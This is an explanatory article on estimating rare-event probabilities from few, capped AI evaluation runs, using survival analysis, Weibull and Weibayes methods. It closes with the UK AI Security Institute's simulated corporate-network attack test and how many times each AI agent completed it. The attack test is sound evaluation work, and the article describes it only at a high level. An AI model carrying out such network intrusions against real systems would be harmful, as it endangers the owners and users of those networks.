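# Estimating the probability of rare outcomes from a few costly AI evaluation runs

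## Rare outcomes, few runs and unfinished observations

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome from a handful of trials is a standard problem in reliability engineering and in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. AI safety has the same problem because some evaluations of AI systems cost a great deal per run. A run is one trial of an evaluation, from its start to the event or to its stop. The event is the outcome that the evaluators time or count: an attack completed, a task failed, a harmful output produced. Evaluators can sometimes pay for only five or ten runs, and they set a cap, a budget of tokens, hours or samples at which a run stops whether or not the event has occurred. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

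Suppose an evaluator lets an AI agent attack a test network ten times and stops each run at 100 million tokens. Three runs reach the event, a completed attack, all well after the first 5 million tokens. The other seven do not reach it. Someone then asks how likely the attack is to succeed within 5 million tokens. The share of runs that succeeded by the cap, 30%, estimates the probability of success within 100 million tokens instead. No run succeeded within 5 million tokens, but zero is a poor estimate of a probability that may be small and still above zero.

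### Early events

If the evaluator could repeat the run indefinitely and let every run continue until the event, the event times would form a distribution. Time is measured in whatever unit the cap uses, such as tokens, hours or samples. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such a distribution by the function F(t), the probability that a randomly chosen unit fails by time t. Its complement, the survival function S(t) = 1 - F(t), is the probability that the unit lasts beyond t. In an AI evaluation, each run is a unit and the event is the failure. In the example, the ten runs give a rough estimate of F(100 million), but the evaluator wants to know F(5 million).

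F(5 million) is in the lower tail of the distribution, which gives the small probability that an event occurs unusually early or at unusually low cost. The lower tail matters for attacks because a success at 5 million tokens costs a twentieth as much as one at 100 million, so many more people can afford to try. It matters for faults in deployed systems because a fault that appears in the first few minutes affects almost every user, whereas one that takes 100 hours of continuous use affects only those who keep going that long. The average event time is a poor guide to either risk, since two systems can have the same average and very different chances of an early event.

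### Runs stopped before the event

The seven unsuccessful runs stopped before the event happened, so we know only that it would have happened after the cap. Such runs are called right-censored because the missing event times lie to the right of the cap on a time axis.

Analysts get wrong estimates if they leave out censored runs or record the cap as the event time for those runs. In the example, leaving them out leaves three runs, all successful, and an estimated success rate of 100% by the cap. Recording the cap treats the seven censored attacks as if they had all succeeded at exactly 100 million tokens. This also makes the estimate of F(100 million) equal to 100%, and it makes the event times look shorter than they are.

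NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example* uses real data from a test of twenty units. Ten failed, at times between 54 and 386 hours, and the other ten were still working when the test ended at 500 hours. The mean of the ten failure times is 277 hours, and counting the survivors as failures at 500 hours raises it to 389. Both figures must be too low, because half of the units lasted longer than 500 hours, by an unknown amount. Treating the survivors as censored gives an estimated mean of 541 hours, though that estimate depends on a model for lifetimes beyond 500 hours. Discarding the survivors would also double the estimated probability of failure within 250 hours, from 25% (five of twenty units) to 50% (five of ten).

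The remedy is to let each run contribute exactly what it showed, through the likelihood: the probability that a given model assigns to the data, as a function of the model's parameters. A run that reached the event at time t contributes the density f(t), which is the probability per unit of time of an event right at t. A run that stopped at c without the event contributes S(c), the probability of getting at least that far. With three events at times t₁, t₂ and t₃ and seven runs stopped at 100 million tokens, the likelihood is

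L = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × f(t₃) × S(100 million)⁷

and in general, with δᵢ = 1 for a run that reached the event and δᵢ = 0 for a censored run, each with recorded time yᵢ,

L = ∏ f(yᵢ)^δᵢ × S(yᵢ)^(1-δᵢ).

The analyst then finds the parameters that maximise L. The seven survival factors are larger under models in which events come late, and the three density factors are larger under models in which events are likely near the observed times.

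This likelihood assumes that the time at which a run would be stopped is independent of the time at which its event would occur, as Makalic and Schmidt (2022) state in *Minimum Message Length Inference of the Weibull Distribution*. A cap fixed in advance satisfies this assumption, but it fails if an evaluator watches the agent and ends the runs that look hopeless. The stopped runs are then the ones with the latest event times, while S(c) only reflects that their events had not occurred by time c, so the likelihood understates how late those events would be.

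### The hazard rate and the Weibull distribution

The likelihood needs a formula for f and S, and the usual route to one goes through the hazard rate, the chance of the event in the next moment, given that it has not happened yet. In symbols h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Adding up the hazard rate from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability of an event by time t follows from it:

F(t) = 1 - exp(-H(t)).

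A constant hazard rate describes a memoryless process, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, where a long wait doesn't change the chance of a click in the next second. An agent attacking a network may behave differently. If it has to map the network and collect passwords before it can take the last step, the hazard rate starts close to zero and rises as the agent makes progress. If the agent tends either to find a way in quickly or to get stuck, the hazard rate falls over time, because the runs still going are mostly stuck ones.

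The Weibull distribution covers all of these cases with two parameters. Its cumulative hazard is a power of time, H(t) = (t/λ)^k, so that

F(t) = 1 - exp(-(t/λ)^k) and h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k-1).

The scale λ sets the unit of time. At t = λ the exponent is -1 for every k, so F(λ) = 1 - 1/e and about 63% of events have happened by then. The shape k determines whether the hazard rate falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Textbooks use different symbols, often β or γ for the shape and η or α for the scale.

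An attacker with 100 million tokens can make one long attempt or twenty attempts of 5 million tokens each. The shape k determines which plan is more likely to succeed. It is the twenty short attempts if k is below 1 and the single long attempt if k is above 1. If k = 1, the two plans are equally likely to succeed.

The Weibull distribution is popular because it fits many kinds of data and has a theoretical justification in one class of cases. When many similar processes compete and the first to finish causes the event, as when a chain breaks at its weakest link, the distribution of the event time approaches a Weibull as the number of processes grows. NIST suggests this may explain why the model works well for capacitors, ball bearings and the strength of materials. An AI agent that could succeed by any of a hundred independent routes resembles the chain, so the argument carries over to it.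 The argument does not carry over to an agent that must complete thirty steps in order, and for that agent the Weibull is only a convenient curve. Other curves can fit about as well. One is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the event time follows a bell curve. On the twenty-unit data, it scored 154.39 on a standard measure of fit where lower is better, and the Weibull scored 154.27, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other.

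For early events the Weibull formula simplifies. When x is small, 1 - exp(-x) is nearly equal to x (the next term in the series is -x²/2), and with x = (t/λ)^k this gives

F(t) ≈ (t/λ)^k when t is much smaller than λ.

A fuel pump example in NIST's handbook, with k = 1.5 and λ = 8,000 hours, can serve as a check. The exact formula gives a 29.8% chance of failure by 4,000 hours, while the approximation gives 35.4%, a noticeable error. For failure by 800 hours, the figures are 3.11% and 3.16%.

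In the approximation, dividing t by ten divides the probability by 10^k. A tenfold cut in the budget therefore makes the event about 3 times less likely if k = 0.5, 10 times if k = 1, 100 times if k = 2 and 1,000 times if k = 3. Going from 100 million tokens to 5 million is a twentyfold cut, which divides the probability by 20 at k = 1, 400 at k = 2 and 8,000 at k = 3. The factors are somewhat smaller in the example, because a probability of 30% at the cap is not quite small enough for the approximation. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the lower tail is a straight line with slope k. Estimating an early probability from later events means extending that line to the left, and the further it is extended, the more an error in the slope distorts the estimate.

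The careless treatments of censored runs are therefore more dangerous than they appeared from the averages. The table shows three Weibull fits to the twenty-unit data. The bottom row uses NIST's shape and scale, and the upper two rows come from applying the same method to the carelessly treated data.

| Treatment of the ten survivors | Shape k | Scale λ (hours) | Probability of failure by 250 hours | Probability of failure by 50 hours |
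|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.1 | 309 | 41% | 0.4% |
| Counted as failures at 500 hours | 3.4 | 431 | 14% | 0.06% |
| Treated as right-censored | 1.7 | 607 | 20% | 1.4% |

Leaving out the survivors removes the long event times, and counting them as failures at the cap gives ten units the same failure time. Both make the times look more tightly bunched than they are, so the fitted shape parameter is far too high and the lower tail is too thin. Counting the cap as the event time makes the estimated probability of failure within 50 hours less than a twentieth of the estimate from the censored analysis, even though one of the twenty units failed at 54 hours.

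The shape k is hard to estimate even when the censored runs are treated correctly. Makalic and Schmidt simulated 100,000 data sets of ten event times each, with no censoring and a true k of 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate of k averaged 1.17, with a typical error (root mean square) of about 0.39. The average error alone would change the factor for a twentyfold cut from 20 to 33, which is unsafe because it understates the chance of an early event. Ten runs with only three events provide less information than each of those data sets. NIST explains that the precision of a fitted model depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of units tested, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. For this reason, analysts with few events often use a fixed-shape model, in which they assume k or borrow it from other data and estimate only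 the scale.

### What ten runs show without a model

Some things can be said about F(5 million) with no assumption about its form. All ten runs passed through their first 5 million tokens without the event. Censoring does not matter for this count, because every run was still under observation at that point. Let p stand for F(5 million), and assume that the runs are independent and have the same p. The probability that a run gets through its first 5 million tokens without the event is then 1 - p, and the probability that n runs all do so is (1 - p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

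(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

If the outcome occurs in none of n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is 1 - 0.05^(1/n). For n = 10, this is 1 - 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. In repeated studies, bounds computed this way would be at or above the true probability at least 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 30% for ten runs and is very accurate for large n.

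Solving the same equation for n gives the number of runs without an event needed to show at 95% confidence that the probability is below p: n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 - p). For a probability of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 29,956 such runs.

An evaluator who cares only about the first 5 million tokens can improve on the 26% bound without using more tokens. Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens can use a billion tokens, which is enough for 200 runs that stop at 5 million. If all 200 were clean, the bound would be 1.5%. However, the evaluator would not learn whether the agent can complete the attack at all.

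When some runs do reach the event, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning. If x of n runs reached the event, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer events would occur with probability α/2, and the lower limit is the value at which x or more would occur with probability α/2, where α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. Three events in ten runs give an interval from 6.7% to 65% for F(100 million), so even the probability of success by the cap, which the runs measured directly, is uncertain by a factor of almost ten. With no events in ten runs, the interval is 0 to 31%. The upper limit is higher than the 26% above because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

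Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply this interval to harmful outputs. They give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, use a classifier to label each answer as harmful or harmless, and compute the interval at 99% confidence. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is), they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped when harmful answers appeared. The lower limit is always zero when the event has not been observed, because no number of runs without the event can show that it is possible.

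Many published error bars use the normal approximation, which takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 - p̂)/n). When no events are observed, p̂ is zero and the error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that the event is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and found that its intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval valid but needlessly wide, and recommend either the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. Their main simulations drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one rate in a hundred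 was below 1%, and the results are weak evidence about rare events. With ten runs and no events, the choice among these three methods makes little difference, since the upper limit of the 95% interval is 28% with either recommended method and 31% with the exact one.

No choice of interval will bring the upper limit of 28% or 31% anywhere near the figures people ask for. Showing that an attack succeeds within 5 million tokens less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 runs without a success. Those runs would use 150 billion tokens, 150 times the most that the original ten could have used. NIST describes the same problem for manufactured parts as a paradox: the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove it. According to the NIST handbook, the usual solutions involve additional assumptions. For the ten runs, the assumption has to be about how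 F(t) falls between 100 million tokens, where there are three events, and 5 million, where there are none.

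## Thirty units and no failures: fixing the shape in reliability engineering

Engineers face the same problem when a product is too reliable to fail during its test, and they often handle it by assuming a value for k, the shape parameter of a Weibull distribution. JMP's *Weibayes Estimates* (2021), a help page for a commercial statistics program, gives an example in which thirty units run for 1,000 hours and none fails. An engineer who wants the probability of failure by 2,000 hours sets k to 1.5 and gets a 95% upper confidence bound of 24.6%. The page gives no reason for choosing 1.5 beyond calling it appropriate for the example.

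Engineers call this method Weibayes. In *Weibull Analysis Handbook* (1983), written for the US Air Force, Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney call it informally Bayesian because it relies on a prior judgement about k. They never prefer it when the data allow them to estimate both parameters. Wayne Nelson, a statistician at General Electric, set out estimates and confidence limits for a known shape in a 1985 paper. He considered them most useful when there are few or no failures and similar data can supply the shape. According to JMP's *Weibayes Report* (2026), the program follows Nelson's procedure and takes its bound for the exponential distribution from William Meeker and Luis Escobar's textbook *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data* (1998).

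### From a known shape to an estimate

If k is known, raising every time to the power k turns the Weibull into a simpler distribution. Let T be a failure time. Then T^k exceeds some value u exactly when T exceeds u^(1/k), so

P(T^k > u) = exp(-(u^(1/k)/λ)^k) = exp(-u/λ^k).

This is the survival function of an exponential distribution with mean λ^k. Raising time to the power k changes the time scale. Measured on the new scale, the unit has a constant hazard rate, so it doesn't age. With k = 2, for example, 100 hours becomes 10,000 and 1,000 hours becomes 1,000,000.

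Write V for the total on the new clock, V = Σyᵢ^k, summed over all units whether they failed or not. With r failures, the likelihood is proportional to

(1/λ^k)^r × exp(-V/λ^k).

Its logarithm is -r ln(λ^k) - V/λ^k plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to λ^k to zero gives the fixed-shape estimate:

λ^k = V/r.

The estimate of λ^k is the total transformed running time, V, divided by the number of failures. In JMP's second example, one of the thirty units fails at 800 hours and the other 29 reach 1,000. With k = 1.5, V is 29 × 1,000^1.5 + 800^1.5. Dividing by one failure and raising the result to the power 1/k gives a λ of about 9,600 hours. The estimated probability of failure by 2,000 hours is then 9.1%.

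### The confidence bound

With no failures, r is zero and the estimate is infinite, so the engineer needs a bound instead. The probability that every unit survives its test is exp(-V/λ^k). Setting it to 0.05, as in the bound without a model, gives

λ^k = V/2.996,

since 2.996 is -ln(0.05). For JMP's thirty units with k = 1.5, this puts the lower bound on λ at about 4,650 hours, and F(2,000) comes out at the 24.6% on the help page.

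When there are failures, the number 2.996 has to grow. On the new clock, the waits between failures, measured in the combined running time of all the units, are independent and exponential with mean λ^k. The total running time up to failure number r + 1, divided by λ^k, is therefore a sum of r + 1 exponential waits with mean 1. Twice such a sum follows the chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom, which every statistics package tabulates. The 95% lower bound is

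λ^k = 2V/χ²(0.95; 2r+2),

where χ²(0.95; 2r+2) is the value that the chi-square variable stays below 95% of the time. For r = 0 it is 5.991, twice 2.996, and the formula reduces to the one above. For r = 1 it is 9.488. With the single failure at 800 hours, the upper bound on F(2,000) rises to 36.3%, four times the estimate of 9.1%.

Whether the bound is exact depends on how the test ends. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, distinguish tests that stop at a set time from tests that stop after a set number of failures. In a test planned to stop at the third failure, V runs up to that failure, and the chi-square value with six degrees of freedom (two per failure) gives an exact bound. Such tests are uncommon because nobody can schedule them. A test that stops at a set time ends between failures, and the formula with 2r + 2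 degrees of freedom counts the next failure as happening at that moment. The units would actually have run longer before failing, so the bound on λ is conservative. Abernethy and colleagues similarly note that in tests without failures, the stated confidence is exact only if the analyst always does the calculation just before the first failure, and otherwise the real confidence is higher.

If thirty units all run to 1,000 hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on F(1,000), the probability of failure by then, is 1 - exp(-2.996/30) = 9.5%. This equals 1 - 0.05^(1/30), the bound that needs no model. If the true probability is below 9.5%, the method cannot give a bound that is too low, because a test with no failures gives 9.5% and any failure raises the bound. If it is above 9.5%, a test with no failures occurs less than 5% of the time. These results assume that k is correct, and the confidence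 level does not account for error in k.

Older engineering documents often use lower confidence levels. Abernethy and colleagues assume that the first failure is imminent and divide V by 1 instead of 2.996. The resulting Weibayes line has a confidence of at least 63%, because exp(-1) is 0.37. An earlier variant, Weibest, divides by 0.693 and has a confidence of at least 50%. For thirty units with no failures, the upper bound on F(1,000) would be 3.3% at 63% confidence and 2.3% at 50%. A Weibayes figure quoted without its confidence level can therefore look three or four times better than the 95% bound.

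The units need not share a cap. ReliaWiki's *1P-Weibull with Zero Failure Data*, which checks a reliability program against published results, reproduces an example from Meeker and Escobar's textbook. In it, 64 units stopped without failure at times between 500 and 4,000. With k = 2, the 95% lower bound on λ is 10,250. (The formula on the page has k as its outer exponent, but the worked value requires 1/k.) The long runs affect this bound the most. One unit that reached 4,000 contributes as much to V as 64 units that stopped at 500 would, because 4,000 is eight times 500 and the assumed shape squares the ratio.

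### How much the assumed shape contributes

JMP's example looks forward, from 1,000 hours to 2,000. For early events the direction is reversed. Suppose the engineer wants to know the probability that a unit fails within its first 100 hours. For n units that all reach a cap c without failing, the 95% upper bound on F(t) is

1 - exp(-(2.996/n) × (t/c)^k).

With n = 30 and c = 1,000 hours, this gives the following bounds.

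| Assumed shape k | Failure by 100 hours | Failure by 1,000 hours | Failure by 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 9.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.010% | 9.5% | 55% |

At the cap, k makes no difference, because (t/c)^k is 1 there whatever k is. Away from the cap it makes all the difference. When the bound at the cap is small, the formula is close to

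(bound at the cap) × (t/c)^k.

For k = 2, this is 9.5% × 0.01, or 0.095%, compared with an exact value of 0.0998%. The 9.5% comes from the thirty units, and the factor of 0.01 comes from assuming k = 2. Without that assumption, the bound for the first 100 hours is also 9.5%. To bring it down to 0.1% by testing alone, the engineer would have to run 2,995 units for 100 hours each without a failure, which is 2,965 more units than the original thirty.

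The table also shows that no value of k is cautious at both short and long times. A high k gives the more pessimistic bound at 2,000 hours, but a low k does at 100 hours. An engineer who sets k high to allow for wear in old units is therefore optimistic about new ones. Advice from reliability practice is often concerned with wear, so it can lead someone who fears an early event to underestimate the risk.

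The scale λ is an awkward way to report such a test because its lower bound depends heavily on k. For the same thirty units, the bound is about 100,000 hours if k = 0.5, 10,000 if k = 1 and 3,200 if k = 2. λ is also the time by which 63% of units fail, which is far beyond anything the test covered. When few units fail, Tian and colleagues recommend replacing λ with the time by which some small share has failed, with the share chosen to suit how many units actually fail in such data. Engineers can judge that time more easily from experience, and its estimate depends less on k.

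Abernethy and colleagues plan a test that runs parts past their required life and extrapolates back to it. A turbine combustor had to be 99% reliable at 1,800 cycles, where failure meant a crack longer than 20 inches, and the engineers assumed a shape of k = 3. Ten combustors that each ran 5,113 cycles without failing would demonstrate this reliability with 90% confidence. Without an assumed shape, the demonstration would need 230 combustors to run 1,800 cycles each without failing, about eight times as many cycles in total. The result depends on k being 3. If k were 2, the same ten runs would show only that at most 2.8% of combustors fail by 1,800 cycles, and if k were 1, at most 7.8%.

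### Where engineers get the shape

The best source for k is a record of earlier failures of the same part by the same mechanism. Abernethy and colleagues describe a compressor case that had failed fifteen times in a large fleet of engines, which gave a k of about 5. The manufacturer redesigned it, and three of the new cases ran without failure, one for 1,600 hours and two for around 3,000. Using k = 5 from the old design, the engineers could say with at least 63% confidence that λ had risen from about 2,100 hours to more than 3,400. At 95% confidence the bound would be about 2,700 hours, still an improvement.

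Physical inspection can show that two groups of parts share a mechanism. In another of their cases, one batch of fuel turbopumps had nine failures involving fire in flight, and the engineers decided to replace its pumps at 175 hours. Two other batches had run for longer without failing. When engineers took some of those pumps apart, they found the same swelling of a plastic bearing cage, only less advanced. This gave them evidence, where they would otherwise have been guessing, that the bad batch's shape k also applied to the good batches. Using that k, they calculated that the good batches' pumps could safely run until 700 hours before being replaced.

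When no record of the part exists, engineers take the shape from similar equipment or from generally accepted values. *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function* (2022) suggests that a new factory use shapes from a sister factory with a similar layout and a longer history, and it uses generally accepted values for its own bearing data. The Pratt & Whitney handbook lists 1.5 as common for fatigue in bearings, and says cracks from repeated heavy loading usually have a k between 2 and 5. Knowing how a part fails may show only whether k is above or below 1. Tian and colleagues note that k must be above 1 if parts fail by wearing out, and that it is below 4 for most mechanisms in the field. Even within that range, the upper bound for the first 100 hours of the thirty-unit test varies from 0.99% at k = 1 to 0.001% at k = 4.

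### The weakest link

The weakest-link argument, mentioned earlier as a reason why the Weibull fits many materials, also says where the shape comes from. Suppose that a system has n links and fails when the first of them fails. Let G(t) be the probability that a single link fails by time t. If the links are independent, the system survives to t only if they all do, so its survival function is (1 - G(t))^n. Suppose also that near zero G follows a power law, G(t) ≈ a × t^k. When n is large, the first failure comes early, where the power law holds, and

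S(t) = (1 - a × t^k)^n ≈ exp(-n × a × t^k).

This is a Weibull distribution with shape k and scale (n × a)^(-1/k). Adding links reduces the scale but does not change the shape. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) presents this argument for the strength of a chain, and *Finite-Size Effects on Return Interval Distributions for Weakest-Link-Scaling Systems* (2013) extends it to times. The middle and upper parts of the link distribution have no effect on the result, because the low tail dominates when there are many links (*Size effects in statistical fracture*, 2009).

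For an agent attacking a network, the argument relates k to the number of steps in a route to the target. Suppose a route has m steps in a fixed order, each with a constant hazard rate. The probability of finishing the route by an early time t is proportional to t^m, because all m steps have to happen within a short period. If many such routes are open and the agent makes progress on all of them independently, the time of the first success is close to a Weibull with k = m. When routes differ in length, the shortest ones dominate at early times. An agent with a hundred five-step routes and a single two-step route has a lower tail with a slope of 2, even if the five-step routes matter much more by the cap. An evaluator who counted the steps of the typical route would set k too high and underestimate the chance of a quick success.

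The argument's assumptions often fail for materials, where it originated. *Size effects in statistical fracture* says they are generally difficult to demonstrate, partly because stresses carry over long distances and correlate regions that the argument treats as independent. In some materials, the failure of one weak region does not break the whole sample, and *Fracture strength* (2014) finds that the strength of large samples then drifts away from the Weibull even if every small piece follows one. *Fracture strength of disordered media* (2011) reaches a similar result for solids with randomly placed microscopic cracks. It calls the common practice of fitting a universal curve and extrapolating into the tails "questionable", because the probability of failure at unusually low loads depends on details of the mechanism that such curves leave out. This is a serious objection to any early-event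 estimate that rests on the form of a curve, and it comes from the field in which the Weibull has its best theoretical support.

### What can go wrong with a borrowed shape

Abernethy and colleagues advise anyone who uses Weibayes to check whether the assumed shape is valid and, if that is doubtful, to try a range of shapes. A common reason for doubt is that the shape was itself estimated from a few failures. They simulated a fleet of 2,000 units with a true k of 3, estimated k at the fifth failure, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median estimate was 3.5, with 294 estimates between 0.5 and 2.5, 392 between 2.5 and 4.5, and 314 higher, some far higher. An analyst who used a shape estimated from five failures would therefore have nearly one chance in three of using a value above 4.5. In an extrapolation to a tenth of the cap, that would make the bound at least 30 times too low.

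Real data sets show the same scatter. Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap*, reanalysed a record of 1,703 aircraft engines in which six bearing cages had failed. They estimated k at 2.04, with a standard 95% interval from 1.24 to 5.67. At a tenth of the cap, the low end of that interval divides the probability by 17 and the high end by about 470,000. They distrust standard intervals with so few failures, and a better method lowers the upper end to 3.58, which still divides the probability by 3,800. Tian and colleagues used the same engines to estimate the share of cages that would fail by 8,000 hours. With both parameters free, the 95% interval ran from 2.6% to 99.99%. They also discuss 1,940 missile motors, of which three had failed at launch. The estimated k was 8.1, which is surprisingly high because most mechanisms in the field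 have values below 4.

A redesign may remove the old failure mode and introduce another with a different shape, and Abernethy and colleagues warn that a Weibayes test may not discover it. Even a small second mode can cause most of the early failures. Suppose that 95% of the cumulative hazard at the cap comes from wear with k = 3, and 5% from a mode with a constant hazard rate. At a tenth of the cap, the cumulative hazard from wear is a thousand times smaller, but that from the constant mode is only ten times smaller, so an early failure is about six times as likely as the assumption of k = 3 implies. At a twentieth of the cap it is 21 times as likely. A test in which all thirty units reach the cap would not reveal the second mode. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that any test without failures has this weakness, because nobody can compare the assumed shape with an observed one unless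 some units run to failure. Minitab's *How to perform a reliability analysis with few or no failures*, a help page for another statistics program, makes the bounds conditional on the historical values being accurate.

Some statisticians replace the single value of k with a probability distribution. Tian and colleagues use an informative prior for the shape, based on what engineers know about the mechanism, and a vague prior for the scale. Huang, Moore and Benitez (2021), in *Further Enhanced Weibayes Method and its Applications*, also base a distribution for k on engineering knowledge, and derive lower bounds on reliability from it. A distribution reflects the uncertainty about k better than a single value does, but averaging over it doesn't give the same result as using the middle value. For the thirty units, the bounds on F(100) are 3.1%, 0.99% and 0.10% for shapes of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their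 plain average is 1.4%, and three quarters of it comes from k = 0.5. If low shapes are at all plausible, the estimated probability of an early event depends largely on them.

### Which of these supports an AI evaluation has

An AI evaluation comes closest to the engineers' best case when the same agent has already attempted the same task many times and the event has occurred often enough to estimate the shape. An evaluator limited to ten runs rarely has that much data. Runs of an earlier model on the same task are the next best thing, but a new model is a changed design in the engineers' sense. It may fail or succeed in ways its predecessor never did, so the warning about undiscovered failure modes applies in full. Finding out whether models share a shape takes data from many models, because attempting the same task does not guarantee that they do.

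Evaluators can read the record of what an agent did in each run, much as engineers can take pumps apart. When a plot suggests a mixture of failure modes, Abernethy and colleagues advise analyzing every failure in a laboratory, then fitting a separate Weibull for each mode and treating failures by other modes as censored. An evaluator could sort successful attacks by route in the same way. With three successes, though, each route would have one or two events at most. That would be enough to show that there are several mechanisms, but not to estimate the Weibull shape for any of them.

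Most shape values used in engineering describe one failure mode of one part. A run of an AI agent is more like a whole engine, which has many competing failure modes. Abernethy and colleagues describe analysing an entire engine with a single Weibull and k = 1, when data on individual parts are missing, as "fraught with difficulties". They prefer to model each mode separately and combine the results. Doing this for an AI agent would require a list of the routes to the event and a shape for each, and an evaluator can't be sure that the list is complete.

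The weakest-link argument only partly applies to an AI evaluation, because it requires many routes with independent progress on each. The routes in one run share an agent, and an agent that has misunderstood the network is slow on all of them, much as long-range stresses link distant parts of a solid. The unit of time is also a problem. Tian and colleagues observe that the missile motors aged by heating and cooling, but the records contained only years since manufacture. Measuring age by such a stand-in spreads out the failure times and lowers the shape k. Tokens are also a stand-in, since two runs that have used 5 million tokens may have made very different progress. A shape derived by counting steps is therefore likely to be too high when time is measured in tokens.

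Assuming only that the hazard rate never falls may be easier to defend than assuming a particular k. The first tenth of the test then contributes at most a tenth of the cumulative hazard, so the bound for k = 1 holds whether or not the distribution is Weibull. For thirty clean runs, the probability of an event in the first tenth is at most 0.99% with 95% confidence. An evaluator who argues that an agent must explore before it can succeed is arguing for this assumption.

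The assumption has to hold for the whole set of runs, and it can fail even if the hazard rate never falls within any single run. Suppose the agent notices a shortcut at the start of one run in twenty. In those runs it succeeds at a constant rate, after 50 hours on average, and in the rest it never does. Thirty runs of up to 1,000 hours would all end without a success 21% of the time. The probability of success within 100 hours would be 4.3%, more than four times the bound of 0.99%.

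## The UK AI Security Institute's network-attack test: ten runs stopped at 100 million tokens

The example of ten attacks with three completions and a cap of 100 million tokens closely matches a real evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

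The attack has 32 steps, from an initial survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and works without human help until it completes the last step or has used 100 million tokens. AISI tracks how many steps the agent has completed at each token count. If the event of interest is completing the whole attack, a run that reaches the token limit first is right-censored.

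The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the target. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to.

### Completions in ten runs

AISI has since given other models the same test with the same cap. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during training) completed the attack in six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed the attack in one of ten runs. The report on that test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), gives the best result by any model as seven of ten.

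OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has two published results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news article on AISI's first report, gives two completions in ten runs. AISI's later post gives three and does not explain the change. AISI may have tested a different version, because The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls the model in AISI's later chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, although AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5. Chance could also easily account for the difference. If a model succeeds 25% of the time, two batches of ten runs give different counts about four times in five.

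| Model | Completions in ten runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 | 2.5% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result by August 2026 | 7 | 35% to 93% |

Ten runs per model are too few for most comparisons. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of its ten runs, and the first checkpoint in three. But if both had the same success rate, nine successes would be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An evaluator would need about forty runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 30% from one of 60%. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are also evidence that the later checkpoint is better. It completed that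 network in three of ten attempts, and the first checkpoint never did.

Seven completions against one is a clearer difference, which equally good models would produce only 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the best model is more reliable than Kimi K3, though picking the highest and lowest of several results makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The two models' intervals still overlap between 35% and 45%, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good.

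Mythos Preview's three completions show that it can complete the attack. They are weaker evidence that it does so more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had none in ten runs. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur 21% of the time. The number of steps completed may be a better way to compare them, because each run is then scored from 0 to 32 instead of as a success or failure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

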